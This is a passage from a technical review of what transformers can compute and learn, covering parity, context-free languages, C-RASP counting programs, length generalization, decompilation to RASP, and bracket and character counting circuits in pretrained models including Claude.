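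Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that this problem is not specific to one construction. As strings get longer, a transformer needs larger weights or more magnification by layer normalization to compute a function as sensitive as parity. Small random changes to the weights usually destroy that magnification. For wide networks and long enough strings, even a tiny change raises the average squared error to about the level of a model that ignores its input. A solution that works at every length therefore needs exact weights, which explains why models trained on short strings fail on longer ones. Scaling the first layer's attention scores by the logarithm of the string length doesn't help.

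Their experiments agree with this. They trained transformers on parity, each at a single length from 4 to 30, and found that parity is learnable on short strings. Successful models trained on longer strings were more sensitive to small weight changes, while for majority the sensitivity changed little with length. During training on parity at length 25, sensitivity rose abruptly just as the loss fell to zero. The theory describes the solutions but not how training reaches them, and it covers only models without a causal mask. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) attributes part of the sensitivity to the feed-forward layer, which has to approximate a function that alternates between even and odd counts.

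Parity becomes much easier if the model writes down intermediate results. For each symbol, it can output the parity of the string so far, which depends only on its previous output and the new symbol. Hahn and Rofin found that such models remained insensitive to small weight changes even on strings of about 300 symbols.

Some of the difficulty is not specific to transformers. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) gives a theorem that gradient descent cannot learn the class of parities in a polynomial number of steps. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves a related limit for training without intermediate steps, and shows that adding the steps makes learning efficient. But these limits apply when the target is one of many possible parities, each using a different subset of the symbols. They can't fully explain why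 transformers struggle to learn ordinary parity, which always uses every symbol and which LSTMs learn. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that transformers often fail to learn complex parity features when an easier pattern in the data provides a shortcut.

### Context-free languages beyond Dyck

Intermediate results give a model more steps on longer strings. A looped transformer does something similar by repeating the same block of layers more times as the input grows. Padding adds blank symbols after the input, and their vectors serve as working space. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much looping and padding is enough to recognize any context-free language. The result assumes hard attention that averages ties, and precision that grows with log N, where N is the input length.

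| Languages | Repetitions grow as | Padding grows as | Padding scale at N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All context-free | log N | N⁶ | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Unambiguous | (log N)² | N³ | 1,000,000 |
| Unambiguous and linear | log N | N² | 10,000 |

The last column leaves out constant factors. The recognizer checks statements of the form "this grammar symbol can produce positions i to j". To finish in about log N rounds, it repeatedly cuts the string's parse tree into parts of at most half the size. This requires statements about stretches with a gap in the middle. Each stretch has four endpoints, so there are about N⁴ such statements. Each can split in about N² ways, which gives N⁶.

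An unambiguous grammar derives each string in at most one way. The recognizer can then work with about N² statements without gaps and N ways to split each, but it has to run a search of about log N steps in each round. A single search is enough for a linear grammar, where each rule produces at most one symbol that can be expanded further. Palindromes, for example, have such a grammar.

These amounts are sufficient, but Jerad and colleagues don't prove that they are necessary. For context-free languages in general, the number of layers probably has to grow with input length. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate Boolean formulas of every length. Dyck-k is context-free but doesn't require this growth, since Hayakawa and Sato's classifier needs only five layers at any nesting depth.

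Jerad and colleagues also trained classifiers with padding that grew only in proportion to N. The table shows the best accuracy from five runs, as a percentage. In the postfix formulas, each operator comes after its arguments.

| Language | Fixed depth | Looped | Looped and padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 85 | 86 | 86 |
| Dyck-2 | 83 | 84 | 87 |
| Palindromes | 68 | 67 | 72 |
| Boolean formulas, postfix | 67 | 75 | 75 |

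Looping helped most on Boolean formulas, the only language in the table that should need extra depth. Dyck-1 is the only language in the table that belongs to a counting logic often used to predict where transformers generalize, and in theory a fixed number of layers is enough for it. But the best fixed-depth model got 15% of the Dyck-1 test strings wrong, and looping reduced that error by only one percentage point.

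## Counting programs written by hand and recovered from trained models

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers can do. Its operations correspond to parts of the network. `select` marks the pairs of positions that meet a condition, like an attention pattern, and `aggregate` averages a sequence over the marked positions, like an attention head's output. Other operations change each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. The histogram program computes how often each token appears in the input. For each position, `select` marks all positions with the same token, and `selector_width` counts them. On "hello" the result is 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

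### Programs that count earlier positions

A RASP program may have no exact counterpart in a standard transformer. RASP permits any comparison between two positions, any computable function in the feed-forward layer, and attention weights of exactly zero, as Yang and Chiang (2024) point out in *Counting Like Transformers*. They therefore defined a narrower language, C-RASP. Every C-RASP program compiles into a transformer that works on strings of any length and uses softmax attention, a causal mask and a start token.

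A C-RASP program is a list of definitions, each of which gives a variable a value at every position of the input string. A yes-or-no variable can test which symbol is at the position, combine other yes-or-no variables, or compare two counts. A count variable gives the number of positions so far where some yes-or-no variable is true, or adds and subtracts other counts. A program cannot multiply two counts, so all comparisons are linear. The program accepts a string if its last variable is "yes" at the last position.

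Yang and Chiang's program for Dyck-1 has seven lines. The table shows the value of each line at the four positions of `())(` and one way to assign the lines to a two-layer transformer.

| Variable | Definition | Values on `())(` | Transformer part |
|---|---|---|---|
| opens | number of `(` so far | 1, 1, 1, 2 | Attention, layer 1 |
| closes | number of `)` so far | 0, 1, 2, 2 | Attention, layer 1 |
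| violation | opens < closes | no, no, yes, no | Feed-forward, layer 1 |
| violations | number of violations so far | 0, 0, 1, 1 | Attention, layer 2 |
| matched | violations = 0 | yes, yes, no, no | Feed-forward, layer 2 |
| balanced | opens = closes | no, yes, no, yes | Feed-forward, layer 1 |
| accepted | matched and balanced | no, yes, no, no | Feed-forward, layer 2 |

The last value is "no", so the program rejects the string. The "yes" at position 2 is also correct, because the prefix `()` is in Dyck-1. The program needs a second attention layer because it counts violations, which themselves depend on counts.

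Each count comes from uniform attention with a start token, as in the averaging construction. Layer normalization removes the position-dependent factor for comparisons that require this.

Temporal counting logic expresses the same programs as single formulas. Writing #[…] for the number of positions so far where a statement is true, the formula for Dyck-1 is

$$\big(\#[\texttt{(}] = \#[\texttt{)}]\big)\;\wedge\;\big(\#\big[\,\#[\texttt{)}] > \#[\texttt{(}]\,\big] = 0\big)$$

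The logic is temporal because a statement can refer only to the current position and earlier ones, just as a causal mask limits attention. Yang and Chiang prove that the logic and C-RASP define the same languages. They also prove a partial converse, that any transformer that stores each number in a fixed number of bits can be translated into the logic.

### Short programs as a predictor of length generalization

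An earlier conjecture was that transformers generalize to longer inputs on exactly the tasks that have a short program in a restricted version of RASP. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this for an idealized learner, using C-RASP.

For each length n, the learner chooses a transformer that is correct on every string up to length n/2 and is nearly as simple as possible. A simple transformer has few layers and heads, small weights, low precision and little position-based attention to distant symbols. If a C-RASP program solves the task, the chosen transformer is also correct on strings up to length n for all large enough n. The program limits how complex the chosen transformers need to be, and only finitely many algorithms are within that limit. Each wrong algorithm fails on some string, so long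 enough training strings rule out all the wrong ones.

The theorem also covers programs that can use periodic position patterns (such as odd and even positions) and fixed short distances (such as the previous symbol). With this information, a program can check whether a string containing only As has even length, but no such program can compute parity when other symbols can appear between the As.

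To show that some tasks have no program, Huang and colleagues again imagine two people who each hold half of the input. If a task has a program, the first person can summarize their half in a number of bits proportional to log N, where N is the length of each half. Copying an arbitrary string needs far more bits, so it has no program. Dyck-2 has none for the same reason. If the first half consists of N opening brackets, only one second half closes them correctly, and checking it requires knowing the type of all N brackets. Hayakawa and Sato's network for Dyck-k avoids this limit by assuming unlimited precision.

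Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. The tests covered eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 regular languages collected by Bhattamishra and colleagues. Huang and colleagues found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Models generalized to the longer inputs on the languages with programs but not on the others. When a program needed no positional information, models without positional encodings also succeeded. The researchers searched for model settings that worked well on strings of up to 100 symbols, so the results show what transformers can achieve with tuning.

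### Programs that are too long and training lengths nobody can compute

The proposal predicts that transformers will generalize on a restricted version of parity in which a string can contain at most 50 As, because a C-RASP program can check for an even number of As by listing the cases 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50. But transformers fail to generalize on this task, as Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*.

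Zetzsche and colleagues resolve the conflict by considering the program's size. The parity program needs 26 cases, while a program that tests for more than 50 As needs only the number 50, which has six binary digits. They prove that, for two restricted classes of C-RASP programs, a number of examples exponential in the program's size is enough to identify the right program. For a limit of k, this bound is exponential in k for restricted parity but only polynomial in k for the threshold test. In their experiments, models generalized much better on threshold tasks than on restricted parity. However, the bound doesn't prove that training needs that many examples.

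The original theorem also doesn't specify how long the training strings must be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) proves that lengths proportional to T² are enough for one-layer programs with constants up to T. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size of a two-layer program.

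The proof uses equations such as x² = 2y² + 1. For any such equation, one can write a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a whole-number solution. If a sufficient training length were computable, one could check all strings up to that length and learn whether the program accepts any string. That would decide whether the equation has a solution, which no algorithm can do for all such equations.

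*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) concludes that C-RASP is too broad a class for numerical guarantees. Yang and colleagues do obtain a guarantee for transformers with fixed precision. It requires strings no longer than exponential in the program's size, and that length is sometimes necessary. This is a worst-case bound, and the models in the experiments generalized after training on strings of only 50 symbols.

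### Multiplying counts by averaging twice

C-RASP can express only counting properties built from linear inequalities and remainders. Transformers can also express those built from polynomial inequalities, which *The Counting Power of Transformers* calls semialgebraic counting properties.

The construction multiplies two counts by averaging twice. Suppose the task is to decide whether the number of As times the number of Bs exceeds the number of Cs, and the input is A A B B C C C followed by an end marker. The first layer averages over all eight tokens and finds that the share of As is 2/8. The feed-forward layer then keeps this number at positions with a B and replaces it with 0 elsewhere, by computing

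$$\max(0,\; u - (1 - v))$$

where u is the share of As and v is 1 at a B and 0 at any other token. The second layer averages the results. Two of the eight positions hold 2/8, so the average is 4/64, which is the product of the two counts divided by 8². To put the Cs on the same scale, the network keeps their share, 3/8, only at the end marker and averages again, which gives 3/64. Since 4/64 is greater than 3/64, the network accepts the string. A polynomial of degree d needs at most d attention layers.

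A C-RASP program can't do this because it can pass only a yes or no from one count to the next, while the construction passes a fraction. Like other averages, these fractions need more precision as the string grows.

The paper also reports training transformers to recognize strings in which the number of Bs is at most the kth power of the number of As. Transformers trained on strings of up to 500 letters were 95% accurate on strings of 501 to 1,000 letters for k = 1, the linear case, and between 94% and 97% accurate for k = 2 to 5. The paper concludes that C-RASP only partly captures what transformers learn efficiently.

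The tests with high powers are weak evidence for this conclusion, although the theorem does not depend on any of the tests. Since 3⁵ is 243 and 4⁵ is 1,024, a string of 501 to 1,000 letters satisfies the condition for k = 5 exactly when it has at least four As. A C-RASP program can express that rule, so a model could pass the whole test without computing a fifth power. The test for k = 2 is better because the required number of As rises from 22 to 32 over the same lengths, but a fixed threshold would still be wrong only for strings with a number of As in that range.

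### Turning trained weights into a program

Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer to follow one of their counting programs by rewarding it both for correct answers and for matching the program's attention patterns. It reached 99.9% accuracy, which shows that a transformer can carry out the program, but not that it would learn the program from ordinary training.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, trained small GPT-2-style models in the usual way and then extracted programs from the weights. The programs are written in D-RASP, a language that uses softmax attention so that it can represent a trained network exactly. With rounded values, restricted weights and no positional information, D-RASP is equivalent to C-RASP.

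The first step rewrites the network as a program. The method replaces the varying scale factor in layer normalization with a fixed one, so the residual stream splits into a sum of contributions from separate paths, such as the path from the token embeddings through one attention head. Each path becomes a variable in the program. Many of these variables have one coordinate per token or position, so they are easier to read than the network's own coordinates.

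The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. For models trained to find the most frequent token, the full program has 56 lines with one layer of four heads and 16,201,616 lines with four such layers.

The second step removes most of these lines. The researchers give each connection a trainable gate that can replace its signal with a learned constant. Training penalizes open gates and any change in the model's output. Pruning starts with connections between whole heads and layers, which avoids writing out millions of lines. Both models trained to find the most frequent token yielded equivalent three-line programs, which compute each token's share and choose the largest.

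In the last step, the researchers try to replace the remaining matrices and feed-forward functions with simple ones from a library, such as "attend to the same token" or "keep only the largest entry". If nothing in the library fits, they examine the function's inputs and outputs by hand. In the published programs, library functions replaced 34% of the attention selections but only 19% of the feed-forward functions.

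Huang and colleagues measure fidelity by match accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the program and the model give the same answer at every position that counts in training. The test inputs had up to 150 symbols. They count a decompilation as successful if match accuracy is at least 90%, and they report the shortest program that reaches this threshold. The threshold is strict because a single disagreement at any of these positions makes the whole input a mismatch. If disagreements were independent, a program that agreed with the model at 99.9% of positions would match it completely on only about 90% of 100-symbol strings.

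### Which models resisted

The method worked for the best model on each of the eight algorithmic tasks where some model generalized to longer inputs. It failed on parity, addition and copying with repeated symbols, where no model generalized. Of the 17 formal languages, models generalized on 14, and the method recovered programs for nine of those.

The other five models generalized but depended on ordinary layer normalization, so fixing its scale changed their predictions too much. One was trained on Dyck-1 with a depth limit of 3. The method succeeded for limits of 2, 4 and 12, so a short program evidently exists for a limit of 3 too. Either this model computes the answer in a more complicated way, or the method can't express what the model does.

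Another of the five recognizes strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. This language has no C-RASP program, so it is not surprising that decompilation failed. But the model was 100% accurate on strings of 101 to 150 symbols, whereas models in the 2024 experiments had failed on this language. Huang and colleagues suggest that their test strings may have been too easy.

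Ten models were trained on each task from different random seeds, and the models that generalized were not always the ones that could be decompiled into programs. On copying strings with no repeated pairs of symbols, all ten generalized but only seven yielded programs. Two models yielded programs on a task that interleaves several majority votes, although none generalized.

Models that don't generalize are difficult partly because the program must also reproduce their errors on long inputs. The researchers therefore retried six such models on inputs of at most 50 symbols, where the models were nearly perfect. This time the method worked on three of the six.

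### The program for brackets of depth at most four

The model for Dyck-1 with a depth limit of 4 has one layer with two heads and predicts the set of legal next symbols. Its program has four lines and uses only one of the heads:

1. Average all tokens so far with equal weights, which gives the shares of start tokens, opening brackets and closing brackets.
2. Apply a feed-forward function to the three shares.
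3. Use the result directly as a score for each possible next symbol.
4. Predict every symbol with a positive score.

The second line contains the thresholds. According to Huang and colleagues, an opening bracket gets a positive score exactly when opens − closes < 4 × starts, a closing bracket when opens > closes, and the end marker when opens = closes. These comparisons give the same results for shares as for counts because all three shares have the same denominator.

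For example, after `(((` the shares are 1/4 for the start token and 3/4 for opening brackets. Since 3/4 is less than 4 × 1/4, another opening bracket is legal. After `()((((` the shares are 1/7 for the start token, 5/7 for opening brackets and 1/7 for closing brackets. The difference between opening and closing brackets is 4/7, which is not less than 4 × 1/7, so another opening bracket is illegal. The start token's share is the unit for measuring depth, as in the averaging construction with a depth limit.

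Yang and colleagues give a handwritten C-RASP program for the same language. It has six lines and classifies whole strings.

| | Handwritten program | Recovered program |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | opens − closes ≤ 4 at every position | `(` is legal if opens − closes < 4 × starts |
| Lower limit | opens − closes ≥ 0 at every position | `)` is legal if opens > closes |
| End of string | opens = closes | End is legal if opens = closes |
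| Check on earlier positions | Yes | No |
| Attention layers | 2 | 1 |

The two upper limits are equivalent, because a depth below 4 before an opening bracket means a depth of at most 4 after it. The recovered program does not check earlier positions because the task gave the model only legal strings, so there were no errors to track. The recovered program would allow the string `())(` to end because its two totals are equal, while the handwritten program would reject it.

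The recovered program matched the model on 99% of test strings, but its second line is still the model's own feed-forward function because nothing in the library replaced it. The thresholds are the researchers' description of that function, based on a sample of its inputs and outputs. As in the averaging construction, the gaps between legal and illegal cases shrink as strings grow, so the thresholds may not hold on strings much longer than those tested.

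The programs for the other two depth limits are less tidy. With a limit of 2, attention gives opening and closing brackets unequal weights, but the program corrects for this by also using the current symbol, and is still perfectly accurate on strings of up to 150 symbols. With a limit of 12, two feed-forward functions partly correct each other. After a single opening bracket, the first lowers the score for another opening bracket and the second raises it. The second also favours ending the string when the share of start tokens is small, which happens in any long string.

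### Whether another program would fit as well

A successful decompilation is stronger evidence of how a trained model works than a handwritten program with the same accuracy, because the method obtains the program by removing parts of the model. The remaining parts are enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on nearly all test strings, but the removed parts may still contribute to the original model's behaviour, since the method also replaces them with constants chosen to preserve the output.

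More than one program can pass this test. For ten of 21 models, every pruning run with at least 90% match accuracy led to the same program, while for the others the program depended on the run. Most of the differences were small. For 17 of the 21 models, each run's computation graph either contained the published graph or was contained in it. Different random seeds also often led to similar programs. All ten models trained to find the most frequent token gave the same program, although pruning had left seven different graphs. There were four distinct programs among the nine recovered for reversing a sequence.

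Further training can also change a model's program without changing its accuracy. At step 3,300, a model that copied sequences without repeated pairs found the next symbol by adding two attention scores, one for each of the last two symbols. By the end of training, it first combined the last three symbols in a feed-forward layer. Both versions were almost perfectly accurate on long inputs.

Even if the bracket program matched the original model on every legal string, two rules would fit equally well. In a legal string, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones, so "the string may end when opens = closes" and "the string may end when opens ≤ closes" always give the same answer. They differ on `())`, where only the second rule lets the string end. Running the original model on such illegal prefixes would show which rule describes it better.

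## Bracket closing and counting in pretrained language models

Pretrained language models learn to close brackets and count characters only as a small part of predicting ordinary text and code. Their tokens also differ from the single symbols used in most small-model experiments. A tokenizer may have separate tokens for `)`, `))` and `)))`, so a model has to choose in a single step how many brackets to close.

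### Choosing the number of closing brackets

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models with 124 million to 7 billion weights on unfinished lines of Python. A typical prompt has the comment `#print the string 454` followed by `print(str(str(454`, and the correct next token is `)))`. The model must therefore output exactly as many closing brackets as there are open ones, not just detect whether any are open. All seven models were at least 99% accurate when the answer was one or two brackets. The table shows their accuracy, in percent, on longer answers.

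| Model | Three brackets | Four brackets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0 | 0 |
| Llama2-7b | 100 | 1 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98 | 87 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100 | 83 |

Within each task, the prompts are the same line of code with a different three-digit number, which may be why so many of the percentages are close to 0% or 100%.

Rai and colleagues tested which attention heads and feed-forward neurons favour the correct bracket token. They multiplied the vector that each component adds to the residual stream by the model's output matrix, which gives how much the component raises each bracket token's score. They counted a component as correct on a prompt if it raised the correct token's score at least as much as the scores of the other three.

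A component that always favours `)` would be perfect on the one-bracket task without computing depth, so the researchers looked for components that were at least 70% accurate on more than one of the four tasks. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 reached 70% on one task, six on two and one on all four. The head that reached it on all four was nearly 100% accurate on each, better than the whole model's average of 96%.

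This head attends mostly to `print`, the function name whose bracket has been open longest and is therefore at the bottom of the stack. Many small models attend to the top instead. Under a causal mask, the vector at `print` can't depend on the brackets that come after it, so it is the same whether one bracket follows or four. The head must get the count either from the exact weight it gives `print` or from the other tokens it attends to, and the attention map does not show which.

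Neurons are less flexible because each writes along a single fixed direction, with a positive or negative coefficient. On one-bracket prompts, a neuron in CodeLlama's layer 19 has an average coefficient of −1.04, which promotes `)`. On four-bracket prompts, the average is 1.29, which promotes `))))` but also `)))`. Rai and colleagues call this noisy promotion and found it throughout the models. Some components usually promoted the correct token, but none promoted a token only when it was correct.

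### Strengthening the reliable heads

Rai and colleagues conclude that models make errors when unreliable components outweigh reliable ones. They ranked the attention heads by how many tasks each one handled well, and then by how selectively it promoted the correct token. They multiplied the outputs of the top heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2, using the same heads for all four tasks.

Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL from 0% to about 100% on both three and four brackets. With 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on every task, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets. Strengthening only neurons helped much less.

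Accuracy on one and two brackets stayed nearly perfect, so a constant push towards longer answers can't explain these gains. The strengthened heads must respond to the number of open brackets. The experiment gives weaker evidence that unreliable components cause the errors, because it left those components in place. Weakening them and checking whether accuracy rises would be a more direct test.

The reliable heads are also partly interchangeable. In Pythia, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy on four brackets to about 100%. But strengthening heads that matter for the task does not always help. In GPT-2 Medium, accuracy fell from about 100% to 4% when the researchers also strengthened five such heads that act at earlier positions.

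Strengthening 20 heads did little harm to general coding. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Llama2 rose from 11.6% to 17.1%, Pythia rose slightly and CodeLlama fell slightly. The same method raised Pythia's accuracy on multiplication from 14% to 35% but left GPT-2 XL at 0% on addition. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic prompts may exaggerate the benefit.

### Averaged depth in a model trained on Python

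OpenAI researchers found a much simpler bracket mechanism in a model they designed to be easy to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which leaves few connections to trace. In one task, the model has to close a flat list with `]` or a nested list with `]]`.

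One head attends almost uniformly and averages a signal that is active at each `[`. A head in a later layer makes `]]` more likely if this average exceeds a threshold. This resembles the handwritten construction that measures depth by averaging, except that the threshold does not shrink as the text gets longer.

Suppose the signal is 1 at each `[` and 0 elsewhere. After ten tokens, the average is 0.1 for a flat list and 0.2 for a doubly nested one, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average is only 0.05, which is below the threshold. The handwritten construction avoids this problem by measuring depth relative to the start token's share.

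Gao and colleagues used their description to predict the model's mistakes. As predicted, the model closed long nested lists with too few brackets, and it closed a flat list with `]]` when a comment before the list contained unmatched opening brackets. This is the most direct test so far of the averaging mechanism in a model trained on real code.

Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may average in the same way, but the failure alone doesn't show this, since softmax can also weaken attention to a single bracket as the text gets longer.

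The same study found that the circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark uses a sharp lookup. One head attends from the end of the string to the opening quotation mark and copies its type, much as small models attend to the top of the stack. Across the tasks, the models still performed well when the researchers fixed everything outside a circuit at its average value, but did badly when the researchers removed the circuit. The quotation circuit does not need nesting depth, so it cannot show whether pretrained models use depth to find the right bracket among several nested types.

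### How Claude tracks the length of a line

Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) examines a more elaborate form of counting, which Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to continue text wrapped to a fixed width. The model can infer the width only from earlier line breaks. To place the next break, it has to estimate the width, the number of characters already on the line and the length of the next word.

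In one example, lines are limited to 50 characters. The current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42, which leaves eight. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model breaks the line.

The model represents the character count as a position on a curve rather than as a single number. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along this curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Counts have similar directions only when they are close together. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinguishable, and giving every count its own dimension would use far more of the model's limited width.

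The curve also allows attention to compare the count with the line width, much as Yao and colleagues' handwritten network compares depths by turning them into angles. In a two-dimensional simplification, a count c has the angle cφ and a line width k has the angle kφ. If an attention head rotates the count forward by e characters, its score is proportional to

$$\cos\big(\varphi\,(c + e - k)\big)$$

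This is largest when k − c = e, that is, when e characters remain. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way and call them boundary heads. These heads attend from the current token to the previous line break, where the model stores the width.

The output of a single boundary head is ambiguous. In the formula, a head with e = 11 has the same score when 5 characters remain as when 17 do. One of Claude's heads does not distinguish these same two cases, but other heads have different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes them.

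Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a three-dimensional version of this rule predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

### Many heads that add up to one count

Claude also needs several heads to compute the character count in the first place. Gurnee and colleagues explain the principle with a model that has only one head. Each token since the last line break gets a fixed attention weight α, and the line break gets whatever weight is left. If the line break contributes 0 and every other token contributes its length ℓ, the output after j tokens is

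$$\alpha\,(\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_j)$$

The line break acts as a start token, but its attention weight falls as the line grows, so the weight on each of the other tokens stays the same. The output is therefore proportional to the tokens' total length instead of their average length. If each of these tokens has weight α = 0.05, this works for at most 20 tokens, because the weights can't add up to more than 1.

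Claude uses several attention heads to count the characters in longer lines. For about the first four tokens after a line break, one head in the first layer attends to the break, and its output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters. The head then spreads its attention over recent tokens, and its output favours a count of about 40, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Other heads make this switch at different points in the line. Together, five heads in the first layer explain 93% of the variation in the count, and eleven heads in the first two layers explain 97%.

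In both Claude and the models Rai and colleagues studied, many components contribute to one answer. But Claude's counting heads cover different parts of the range of counts, while many of the bracket components promote wrong answers along with the right one. Nobody has tested whether the two cases share a mechanism, apart from the residual stream adding up the components' outputs, which it always does.

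### Changing Claude's count

Several interventions support the account of line breaking. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions that carry the character count, Claude's predictions got much worse at line breaks but changed little elsewhere. In the aluminum example, they replaced the activations for 42 characters with the average activations for other counts. Changing only the six count dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Editing the estimate of the remaining characters had the same effect.

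Some inserted text can disrupt the count. Some counting heads attend to `@@`, which marks positions in lists of code changes. Inserting `@@` into the aluminum example, without changing the line's length, drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested had only a moderate effect. Insertions that drew more of the counting heads' attention away also tended to lower the probability of a line break more.

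These experiments show that Claude uses both quantities, although the precise edits were made to only one example. They do not show what every head does, and Gurnee and colleagues do not settle how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applied the same line-wrapping test to openly available models and found that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

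### Tokenization and written-out counting

Claude can estimate line length from typical token lengths, but to count a particular letter it needs the spelling of each token. The model receives each token as a single vector, with no list of its letters, so it has to learn the spelling from its training text.

Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, measured how tokenization affects counting in GPT-4o mini. They asked the model to count the letter a in random strings of a and b, and varied the punctuation between letters to control how the tokenizer split each string. The table gives accuracy in percent, with and without written steps before the answer.

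| Format | 10–20 letters, answer only | 10–20 letters, written steps | 30–40 letters, answer only | 30–40 letters, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separators | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0 | 55.4 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| Each letter a separate token | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

As with parity, written steps help because the model only has to update a running result after each letter. If a token contains three letters, the model also has to work out how many of them are "a", and one mistake makes the final count wrong. This explains why written steps helped most when every letter had its own token.

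Zhang and colleagues argue that transformers need written steps because counting takes more sequential steps as the input grows. That is true of counting one item at a time, but a single attention layer can count all the tokens at once, as in the histogram constructions. Zhang and colleagues' results show that written steps helped this model, but not that counting is impossible without them.

### Letter counts inside the model

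A model may fail to report a count even when its activations contain information about it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The models had to answer 1, 2 or 3 immediately. Most had accuracy close to the 33% expected from guessing, and many almost always gave the same answer. Yet probes on the word's last token recovered the letter count with over 80% accuracy in most layers.

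Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right answer and then suppress it in their last layers. The probes only partly support this, because the researchers trained a separate probe for each letter. A probe for the letter i can succeed if the activations contain the word's spelling, but the model also has to select the letter named in the prompt.

To look for suppression, they converted the activations at each layer into predictions and tracked how far the correct answer fell behind the model's final answer. The gap grew in the last layers, but they measured it only on prompts the model got wrong, so the correct answer was bound to be behind by the last layer. Activation patching gives some separate evidence: one head in the last layer of a Qwen model consistently worked against the correct answer. This resembles the competition that Rai and colleagues describe. A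 stronger test would be to switch such components off and measure accuracy.

### Recent results on character counting

Newer models do much better on a related task, counting the characters in a string. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion weights. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights scored 70%, 88% and 96% on this task.

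Tokenization still affected the results. Without written reasoning or worked examples, accuracy on English words fell from 98% for single-token words to 46% for words of six or more tokens. Length may explain part of the drop, since words with more tokens are usually longer. A better comparison is between the English words and random strings with the same distribution of lengths. The random strings average 1.9 characters per token and the English words 3.2. Across the benchmark's tasks, 25 comparisons showed a clear difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them. This suggests that characters are harder to count when each token contains more of them.

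Reasoning before answering did not always help. With four examples, Qwen3.6-27B recognized palindromes with 95% accuracy when it answered directly and 89% when it reasoned first. All the models did poorly at extracting the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. With four examples, the best model, GPT-OSS-20B, succeeded on only 6.75% of the documents.
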